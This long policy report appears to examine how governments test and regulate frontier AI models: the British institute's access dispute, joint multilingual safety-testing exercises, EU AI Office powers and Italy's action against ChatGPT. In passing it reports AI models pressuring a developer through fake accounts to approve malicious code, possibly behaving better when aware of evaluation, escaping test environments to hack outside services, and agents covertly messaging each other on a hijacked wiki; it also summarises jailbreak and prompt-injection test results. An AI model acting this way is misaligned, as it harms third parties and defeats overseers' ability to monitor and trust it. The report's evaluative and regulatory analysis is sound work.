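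The institute's tests can also produce a different explanation of a model's behaviour from the developer's. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an evaluation by the institute in which Mythos 5, released in June, used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute agreed that it was the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because their training had improved or because they were aware of being evaluated. A government that plans to let such a model work unsupervised in its tax office needs to know which, because good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how the model will behave in use if it depends on the model recognising the test. Officials who heard only from the developer might never learn of the second explanation.

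The institute could continue some of its work even if it lost all early access. Inspect would remain free to use, and the institute could still test open-weight models and any model on general sale. It has found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. This helps a government planning its defences estimate how long it has before anyone can download a model with an ability described in a system card. The estimate is less useful in the first weeks of a model like Mythos 5.1, when the government has to decide whether to act at all.

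The White House had asked for a delay, not a permanent ban, and a short delay would do little harm if developers waited for the British tests before releasing their models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without waiting. The institute can still describe a model's weaknesses after release, but the developer can no longer fix them before customers start using it.

### Whether the reversal shows resilience

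Britain regained access fairly quickly and without any public retaliation, which is some evidence that the arrangement can survive a dispute. The White House backed down faster than a pessimist would have predicted. Before the dispute, Herbie Bradley, who helped to set up the institute, had told CEPA that its partnership with the US government was "very robust".

The interruption lasted longer than the 17 days that Cavanaugh and Camilleri count between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without British testing on 1 September, 40 days before the reversal became public. Its previous Mythos model had come out 12 weeks before Mythos 5.1, so the institute was shut out for nearly half as long as the time between the two releases.

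The way Britain recovered its access is also hard to copy. Britain had a minister whom Washington would listen to, an intelligence alliance and a testing body whose work American developers value. A country that depends on British reports has no part in such negotiations. The reversal also did not change the institute's legal position. According to Reuters, American developers may now share models with Britain without coming into conflict with the administration, but nothing obliges them to do so. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted, and they suggest that it put more effort into work that does not depend on such access, such as setting requirements for private testing firms.

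Britain is inviting more countries to depend on the institute. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he was opening up its capabilities and expertise to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The institute is also due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting. Experienced testers could greatly help a small ministry, particularly in interpreting results. But Burnham asked the AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation, which they can decline. Britain could pass a law to compel them, but would then have to enforce it against companies in California.

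## Joint model testing by national AI safety institutes

Small countries can test AI models jointly with larger ones instead of depending entirely on British reports. Some have done so through a network of AI safety institutes that governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

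In December 2025 the members renamed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name fits the joint work, because the members have mostly studied how to test models and have warned against reading too much into the scores.

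| Exercise | Models tested | Languages | Size | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one of the tests | Three public tests | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| Refusals, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | 10 | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts | Singapore, Japan, Britain |
| Fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | One closed and one open-weight model, unnamed | 9 | 156 tasks per language | Singapore |
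| Cybersecurity, July 2025 | Two open-weight models, unnamed | Not compared | 119 tasks, ten attempts at each | Britain |

### One model, three scores

In the pilot, American, British and Singaporean testers gave the same model the same public tests to see whether their results would match. On a set of school maths problems, the model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States', according to *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), by Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together and found that their software extracted the model's answers differently and allowed it different amounts of text for its reasoning. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after debugging, but a team working alone would have had little reason to suspect that 89.9% was wrong.

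On a reading test, the model's scores differed because the teams prompted it differently. The American team told it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions, and the model scored 82.7. It scored 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for Britain, which both used basic instructions.

The Americans also ran a test in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba. But the worked examples that accompanied each question were all in English, so the test may have understated the model's ability in the other languages.

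### Refusals in ten languages

The next exercise tested whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and Britain as the leaders of the exercise. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Singapore ran them in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Another AI model marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and then people from the institutes marked the answers too.

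*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human evaluators judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, though privacy safeguards were weaker in English than in some of them. The largest gaps were in jailbreaking. In Japan's test, attacks that tried to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

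The AI judge was a bigger problem than chance variation. Repeat runs in English and Japanese gave consistent results, but the judge's ratings differed from the human markers' on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the human markers found 81 unacceptable. The judge flagged only 41 of these and no others. Across languages, it most often wrongly accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

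Kenya's testers reported that the judge made mistakes in both directions in Kiswahili. It marked some safe answers as unsafe, and it failed to recognise a refusal that opened with the Kiswahili for "Sorry, I can't".

The human marks were also imperfect. South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds on a second reading. The markers could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced their own marks, so the true gap between human and machine may be wider. A single native speaker marked all the Telugu answers. Some of the Telugu prompts had been translated from Japanese via English, and many answers counted as harmless only because they were irrelevant to the question.

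### Agents that commit fraud

The exercise published in July 2025 tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two parts, one of which was led by Singapore and tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data was at risk. Some tasks explicitly asked the agent to do something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but either a file or web page contained a malicious instruction or the request was vague enough that an agent could leak a password by mistake.

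The larger, closed model passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller, open-weight one 23%. These scores reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or could not complete it. In English, about 30% of innocent tasks failed in execution.

Incompetence could also make a model look safe. The smaller model scored 8 percentage points higher on data leaks in Farsi than in English. Canada's testers concluded that this was because it was worse at using the tools that the malicious instructions required, not because it was more cautious. A government that saw only the scores would have concluded that the model was more cautious in Farsi. The testers expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

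This time the organisers used two AI judges and did not show their verdicts to the human markers. One judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Marking is the task a small institute would most like to automate, but it still needs fluent speakers to mark in these languages.

South Korea also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on the closed model's safety. Larger models were generally safer than smaller ones, with one unexplained exception in the fraud tests.

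### Settings and faults in the hacking tests

The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the tests, along with Britain and Australia, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse the results. The testers changed one setting at a time to see which mattered. Britain led the cybersecurity part, which used capture-the-flag exercises from two public collections.

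The choice of test affected success rates most. The two models succeeded in about 57% and 68% of attempts on the easier test, but in only 8% and 11% on the harder one. Raising the temperature clearly lowered one model's performance and barely affected the other's. Running ten attempts at each task instead of five reduced the uncertainty only slightly.

Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (word fragments), brought almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warn that stronger models may need more, as Claude Mythos Preview did in the British institute's tests, so a limit kept low to save money may be too low for them.

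The testers also found faults in the tests. A keyword search of the transcripts found signs of technical problems, such as missing files, in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. In one task, the instructions referred to "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The models might have been able to work around some of these problems, so the tests were not to blame for every failure, but an institute that didn't read the transcripts would have attributed them all to the models.

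### The consensus of February 2026

The network does not appear to have run another joint exercise in 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February, lists eight points the network's members agreed on, based on what they had learned. Most concern good practice in automated evaluations.

The members agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, and choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. Evaluators should check their results for faults, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short. Their reports should describe each evaluation separately, give enough detail for others to repeat it, state the uncertainty, and explain the main findings in terms non-specialists can follow. Evaluators should also consider other languages and cultures, because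 safeguards may work differently in them.

This advice is basic, but it would prepare an official to question a system card's claim of 99 refusals in 100. They would still not know what to do with the answers, because none of the eight points covers how bad a result must be before a government should act.

The members did not settle whether every evaluation should start from a risk model, as the British institute's do, or what to test first when resources are short. They disagreed about how flexible report templates should be, and left open how much to publish and how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model.

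The American testing center hosted the talks that led to the document. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), called the consensus preliminary, said it reflected many of the center's own efforts, and promised the center would continue to advocate for US interests in the network. A small member that adopts the network's methods therefore adopts much American practice. This hardly matters for advice on reading transcripts, but it could matter more if the network starts to choose which risks to test.

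The network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first best-practice guide (NAAIMES, 2026). According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, improve elicitation and find errors. France's institute separately advised evaluators with few resources to ask first what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. It recommended starting with light tests and going deeper only if they find something. This is sensible for a small budget, but it has the same weakness as the first tier of British testing.

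### What Kenya gained

Kenya's institute began by marking Kiswahili answers in the February 2025 exercise. By July it had written ten fraud tasks with simulated tools and was also helping to analyse the hacking tests. Singapore ran the models and sent out marking guides and a score calculator, so Kenya could do its share of the language work with fluent, careful staff and little computing power. Cohen and Levinthal's argument about firms suggests that doing this work teaches more than reading someone else's report, because people who have marked hundreds of answers know how a score can go wrong.

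The Kenyan tasks covered phishing and impersonation, and some mentioned M-Pesa, the country's main mobile-money service. They are a step towards a test that an East African telecoms regulator could use for mobile-money scams. Kenya's testers found that in Kiswahili the closed model passed 49% of the fraud tasks and the open-weight model 16%. The closed model passed all 13 fraud tasks that contained a hidden malicious instruction, while the open-weight model failed them all. But in one task the closed model agreed to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who was asking.

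The regulator still could not have acted on these results. The Kenyan write-up combines the ten local tasks with 67 others, and ten tasks would be too few to support a firm conclusion. More importantly, the published report does not name the models. The institutes that ran the tests presumably know which models they tested, but a regulator outside the network cannot tell whether the model that failed all 13 tasks is the one its citizens use on their phones.

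### What membership does not provide

The joint exercises gave small institutes no early access to new models. The testers used only open-weight models, except for one closed agent and one closed judge, and there is no sign that either was unreleased. Britain cannot simply share its early access, which rests on voluntary agreements with developers.

The exercises also avoided the most sensitive subjects, covering crime, privacy and public hacking puzzles but not biological or chemical weapons. *AI Safety Institutes* reports that some national security tests are open only to government bodies cleared to handle secret information, and that differences in legal mandates make it harder for institutes to share their findings. In a paper for the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, but would withhold test material on weapons and hacking, along with details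 of successful jailbreaks. Withholding this material is reasonable, because a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon may itself contain useful instructions. But it leaves a country with no weapons specialists dependent on its allies to assess the risks that could do the most damage.

The United States helped lead the pilot but is not among the participants in either 2025 exercise, although the hacking tests used software from its testing center. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the United States attended the network's July 2025 meeting. The department's list of attendees does not include Kenya, which had worked on both parts of the exercise presented there.

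### The assurance divide

Most countries are not members of the network. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes a gap between rich and developing economies in "AI assurance", the work of assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy and telling others the result. The brief draws partly on interviews with 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa.

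Existing tests fit rich countries best, which is one part of the divide. Dias gives the example of a widely used bias test that covers race, religion, gender and several other characteristics but leaves out caste, a common basis of discrimination in India. Before local evaluators could test a model with a version made for India, they had to check the questions by hand, hire people to judge whether the questions made sense there, translate them into seven languages, verify the translations and devise new measures.

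Governments also face a shortage of money, skills and equipment. Paid access to a closed model for one evaluation project can cost thousands of dollars, and only 33 countries host data centres that can train or run AI. Dias also mentions weak representation in international forums and fear of diplomatic backlash. The brief recommends that governments start with their own assessment of national risks, choose suitable methods and criteria, invest in skills and infrastructure, and pool resources with other countries.

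The joint exercises have done more to address the poor fit than the shortage of resources. They also suggest that the poor fit is not limited to poorer countries. In February 2025 the AI judge performed worst in Japanese and also had trouble with French and Korean. Interviews with practitioners are good evidence of the obstacles they meet, but weaker evidence of how much harm the missing tests have caused.

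India is important to the network's work but is not one of its ten members. It has the second-largest number of ChatGPT users, after the United States, and the network arranged to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026. In the joint exercise, Singapore translated and marked the Hindi tasks, and Canada handled Telugu. For the Hindi version, Singapore replaced M-Pesa in the Kenyan tasks with Airtel Money, which its testers thought suitable, though not always an exact equivalent. India's own evaluators had already rebuilt a bias test around caste and seem well placed to do such work themselves.

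### Testing open-weight models in Africa

A country outside the network can still download an open-weight model and test it without permission. An essay from Brookings, an American think tank, examines this as a way for African researchers to take part in AI safety. They could look for faults that foreign developers had missed, retrain a model to behave more safely and decide for themselves what counts as acceptable behaviour. The essay presents the idea favourably but expresses doubt that it is enough.

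Its main objection is that African testers would still depend on developers, who decide what to release and can change their minds. One African safety researcher reported meeting scepticism when he asked for access to models. The objection is much stronger for access over the internet, which the essay counts as a form of openness, than for downloaded models. With downloaded models, the danger is that a developer stops publishing new ones, leaving testers with an ageing model while people around them use better ones.

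Cost is another obstacle. In a survey of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform, only 1% had their own specialised AI chips. Another 4% paid to use them over the internet, most of whom could afford only about two hours a day on an old chip. The rest relied on ordinary laptops or free services with tight limits. Buying one such chip would cost 75% of annual GDP per person in Kenya. These figures describe individuals, and a government could afford far more. A model the size of Gemma 2 27B can run on one or two such chips, but Kimi K3, a much stronger open-weight model, needs dozens.

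The essay also points to frequent power cuts and poor internet access. These problems matter less for testing AI than for using it widely, because a ministry can rent computers in another country. The lack of interest in safety may be harder to overcome, since most African AI funding goes to health, farming and education. The essay suggests that researchers seek a share of this money by showing how unsafe models would damage those projects. For example, a school system that plans to use an AI tutor has good reason to pay someone to test whether the tutor misinforms pupils.

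It also suggests that African testers specialise in work that developers need and cannot easily do themselves, such as testing in African languages, and offer it in return for access to closed models. Kenya's ten fraud tasks are a small example of the expertise it could offer. Whether developers would accept this trade is unclear. They have reason to want the results, but they could hire Kiswahili speakers directly and keep the findings private.

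## The European AI Office: legal powers over developers based elsewhere

The European Union can demand access to a closed model by law and fine a developer that refuses, whereas African testers have to offer the developer something in return. The EU's leverage comes from its market of about 450 million people, because any company that sells AI models there must obey the EU's AI Act, wherever it is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on AI models through a department called the AI Office.

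The EU has at least one developer, the French company Mistral AI, which trains its own models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Mistral with Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories of the EU's code of practice for such models. But the European Commission accepts in its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that frontier capabilities come mainly from outside the EU, and that foreigners often decide who may use them.

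### The powers that took effect in August 2026

The rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of the most advanced ones have extra duties to limit "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm such as a cyberattack or a model escaping human control. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

Articles 91, 92 and 93 contain the main powers, and the Commission's website gives their current text. Christoph describes the fines under Article 101.

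| Power | What the Commission can ask for | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Documents (Article 91) | Technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance | It must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Access to the model, including source code | The documents are insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk; it must first consult the AI Board of member states |
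| Measures (Article 93) | Compliance, steps to reduce a risk, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate; to demand steps against a systemic risk, it needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| Fines (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer must first have a chance to respond |

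The Commission can fine a developer that withholds documents or access, even though the first three articles call these demands "requests". For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum fine at over €9 billion. The Office can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it demands access or measures. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

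*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to ask for a model's weights (its parameters), the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed and make the developer switch off logging so that the company does not see what the evaluators tried. In an urgent case, it can block a release before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the AI Act.

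Later amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, left these powers intact. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), they postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. They also extended the AI Office's supervision to AI systems whose provider made the underlying model and to those built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

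### Where the powers run out

Lawyers disagree about whether the Office can act on models that developers are still testing. In summer 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, says the Act is product legislation, built around ideas such as "placing on the market", so it is unclear how the powers apply before a release. The Commission replies that the duty to limit systemic risk runs from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Even if the Commission is right, ordering a model's withdrawal from the market would have little effect before the developer has put it there.

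Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue in *When AI Agents Attack* that the EU wrote its rules for human operators and static software, and that these rules are poorly suited to agents that act on their own at machine speed.

The Act is also little use to a government that wants access to a model and cannot get it. Its heaviest sanction is removing a model from the EU market, which would not have helped ENISA get access to Mythos. An order for access could also conflict with American law. If the AI Office ordered Anthropic to hand over a model's weights while an export-control letter like the one of June 2026 was in force, the company could not comply with both unless the US government granted a licence.

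### What developers tell the Office

Most of what the Office knows about advanced models comes through the Code of Practice, which sets out one way to comply with the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but the Commission has said it will trust signatories more and ask other companies more questions. According to Christoph, Meta was the most prominent developer that had not signed by May 2026.

Under the Code, the developer of an advanced model sends the Office three kinds of document. A safety framework explains how the company will identify severe risks and decide which are acceptable. A model report applies the framework to one model, and the developer must attach any reports by outside evaluators. An incident report describes a serious failure, including the harm, the model's part in it and the root cause. The initial report on an incident is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity,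 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Updates are due every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

The Office can check some of this itself. Its staff can see whether a document is missing or vague, and the Commission has already pressed developers that had not published summaries of their training data. Staff can also test claims about a product on sale by buying a subscription. If a developer reported that its model's safeguards refused 99 of 100 requests for help with fraud, they could repeat the test in Polish or Greek. An evaluation order would also let them measure the model's hacking skills with its safeguards off, if they had good tests and people to run them.

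They must largely take other claims from the developer, including how much computing power went into training, how unreleased models behave inside the company, and how many incidents there have been. The Commission can demand records on all of these, but the company keeps them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers complained that the Act's most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims such as computing power and test results. Test results are probably much easier to verify than computing power, because a tester with access to the model can try to reproduce them.

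Incident reports have been the weakest of the three so far. The Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit a required report after its models escaped a test in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. In another case, OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months, wrote about 18,000 posts and used the site to pass messages to each other. OpenAI eventually filed a report, but a Commission spokesman would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The incident happened in the spring and became public around the beginning of September.

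OpenAI had some excuse for its handling of the wiki incident. The Code sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents does not clearly fit either category. A better definition would close that gap, but it would not help the Office detect an incident that a developer chose not to report. The Office now has a confidential whistleblower channel, which might reveal such incidents.

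### The Office's own experts

In December 2024, the AI Office had about 85 staff, about 30 of whom worked on implementing the Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* by Voss (2024), a member of the European Parliament who was arguing for more than 200. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later told Parliament in a written answer that the Office had over 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit at 36, perhaps because of a different date or way of counting.

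Forty people is a respectable team by most governments' standards, but they have a lot to supervise. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. In late 2025 the Office planned to hire 53 more people, but *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) links those posts to the Office's additional duties, so they may have added little to its capacity to test models.

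Britain has competed for the same experts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that at least two members of the Office had moved to the British institute that year. The institute started with £100 million, more than double the Office's €46.5 million, and with more freedom from ordinary civil service procedures.

The Commission can hire outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, keep a standing list, or use ordinary procurement. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider any contract with an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but it could shrink an already small field, because the Code tells developers to use outside evaluators too, and the best ones are likely to have worked for a developer. METR, for instance, has tested Anthropic's Mythos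 5.1, and the Commission would have to consider any contract between the two. Most of the leading organisations that test models before release are also outside the EU.

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office and national authorities. It can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which is grounds for ordering an evaluation, and it can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The Commission can also appoint panel members as evaluators without an open call. The panel first met only shortly before enforcement began. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped lead the World Internet Conference's study of 24 countries. The Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist whose subjects include model testing, as its lead scientific adviser.

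### National authorities

The AI Office deals with models, but national authorities enforce the Act's rules for most AI systems, such as a bank's chatbot built on another company's model. Member states had to name these authorities by 2 August 2025. CADE's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models now in effect* noted at the time that many member states were expected to miss the deadline.

By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission of their "single contact point" for supervision. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites this figure from a briefing by the European Parliament's think tank. Some of the other 19 states may have chosen an authority without completing the paperwork, so probably fewer than 19 had done nothing.

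Much less is public about what these authorities know. The Commission warned in its August announcement that enforcement would depend on states giving their authorities adequate resources. Postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 gives late starters more time to recruit. Some regulators have experience from other fields, including the data protection authorities that have brought cases against AI companies.

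Member states' limited capacity matters less for frontier models because the AI Office supervises them on behalf of all 27. Estonia and Malta, for example, do not need their own teams to demand documents from OpenAI. Christoph considers this an advantage over EU data protection law, where enforcement is split among national authorities and some have lacked resources. But national authorities still have to judge what a model does inside a local product, so they will need to understand the Office's findings, and the Office will have to share enough of them to be useful.

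### The action plan for testing

On 7 July 2026, less than four weeks before the enforcement powers took effect, the Commission published its action plan on cybersecurity and AI. The plan describes an urgent need for some of the world's expertise in pre-release model testing to be based in the EU.

The Commission's main planned measure is an "EU evaluation capacity", due in 2027. It must cover cybersecurity and might also cover subjects such as biology. Developers could use it as the outside evaluator that the Code calls for, and the AI Office would receive the results with the model report. The evaluation capacity would not certify models. The Commission also intends to propose criteria for qualified evaluators.

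A European option would help, but the plan doesn't require anyone to use it, so developers could still choose an American evaluator. The timing is also awkward, because for at least the first five months in which the Commission can order an evaluation, it has to rely on its own small unit and whatever experts it can hire.

Two other projects were due by the end of 2026. In one, ENISA and the Commission's research centre are to build a secure platform where public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure can test AI for cyber defence on simulated networks. Participants bring their own access to a model and pay their own costs. They can use the platform to learn whether a model can help defend a hospital, for example, but the plan says the platform is not for checking compliance with the AI Act.

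The second project is a "blueprint" for access to restricted models like Mythos. It will set out which European organisations should qualify, how they should protect the models, and what the EU should do if a developer or foreign government cuts off access. The blueprint creates no new obligations, so developers could ignore it. Still, agreed criteria might have shortened the weeks of talks that preceded ENISA's invitation.

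The plan also calls for the EU to build its own frontier models, at a cost of hundreds of billions of euros, most of it private money. By Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate, testing costs far less, so a lack of money is probably not why the EU doesn't have a larger team of testers.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It sent them to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Office asked how developers protect their models from security threats, allow independent testing, and monitor models after release. Developers of the most advanced models had to answer additional questions.

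The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. One case was the attack on Hugging Face, and the other involved an Anthropic model that got into the systems of three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, adds that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures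 insufficient. By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

The Commission does not appear to have ordered an evaluation, fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers. That is not surprising after four months. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of starting to enforce the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. In January 2026, the Commission also used that law to open an investigation into X over sexually explicit images linked to the chatbot Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*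 (2026).

### Whether legal power makes up for thin expertise

An optimist would say that a regulator with strong powers does not need to do everything itself, because it can make the developer run the tests, explain the results and pay outside evaluators, and can punish lies. Christoph thinks that early action under the Digital Services Act changed how platforms behaved even before any fines. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in their dealings with the Office, says it had "done its homework" in its first requests. The Office's follow-up questions to OpenAI and Anthropic also suggest competence, since somebody there must have read the companies' disclosures closely enough to see that they were incomplete.

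But those questions came after the incidents were public. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. He believes the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, raised a related problem with Soares. A developer can reply that it has fixed the fault or replaced the model. The regulator then has to judge whether the same thing could happen again, which it cannot do by fining the developer or obtaining another document from it.

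Benifei's view seems closer to the truth. The Office can use its legal powers to get the access that Britain gets through developers' goodwill, and to enforce rules, which the British institute cannot do. Those powers are still a poor substitute for testing and interpretation. The AI Office has no public result yet to compare with the British institute's work on GPT-5, though it has had its full powers for only a few months and may have achieved more in confidential talks.

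Most states could not reproduce even the legal half of this arrangement. A small country could copy Articles 91 to 93 and threaten the same fine of 3% of worldwide turnover, but that would be far more than a large developer earns in the country, so the developer could stop selling there.

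## Data protection authorities acting as AI regulators

A country can sometimes make a foreign developer change its product without an AI law. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, did so in spring 2023, more than three years before the European AI Office had enforcement powers. Authorities in South Korea, Brazil and Ireland later took similar action against Chinese and American companies.

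Data protection authorities enforce the law on personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. Most of them existed long before ChatGPT, so they already had staff and procedures. In the EU they apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers even companies with no European office if they offer services to people in the EU. The authorities can demand information, fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and order it to stop processing personal data. An order to stop is especially powerful against a chatbot, which cannot answer people without processing what they type. When Italy's authority, the Garante, issued one against ChatGPT, a commentary in Il Foglio (2023) pointed out that Europe's data protection rules were already a form of AI regulation.

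### Italy and ChatGPT

The Italian case began with a software bug. On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations, and the names, email addresses and partial card details of some subscribers may also have been visible. The Garante learned of the bug from the press and opened a much broader inquiry. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the regulator suspected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and had not properly told people about it. It was also concerned that ChatGPT gave false information about individuals and had no age check.

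The Garante had no AI law to rely on, but on 30 March its president used an emergency procedure to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. The company had to explain its training to the public, let users and non-users object to the use of their data, correct or delete false information about people, and ask users their age. OpenAI reported on 28 April, less than a month after the order, that it had met the first seven, and IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* records that the Garante let the service return.

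The Garante built its case largely on OpenAI's written answers and internal documents. It learned, for example, that over 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. Some of its questions were fairly technical. When it asked whether OpenAI used particular methods to detect names and dates in text, and how the company handled them during training, OpenAI referred it to an earlier answer.

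The finding on legal basis depended mostly on dates, so a careful lawyer could have reached it without knowing how a language model works. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but the first draft of its data protection assessment was dated 24 February 2023, and a second document was undated. The Garante concluded that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen a legal basis before it started training.

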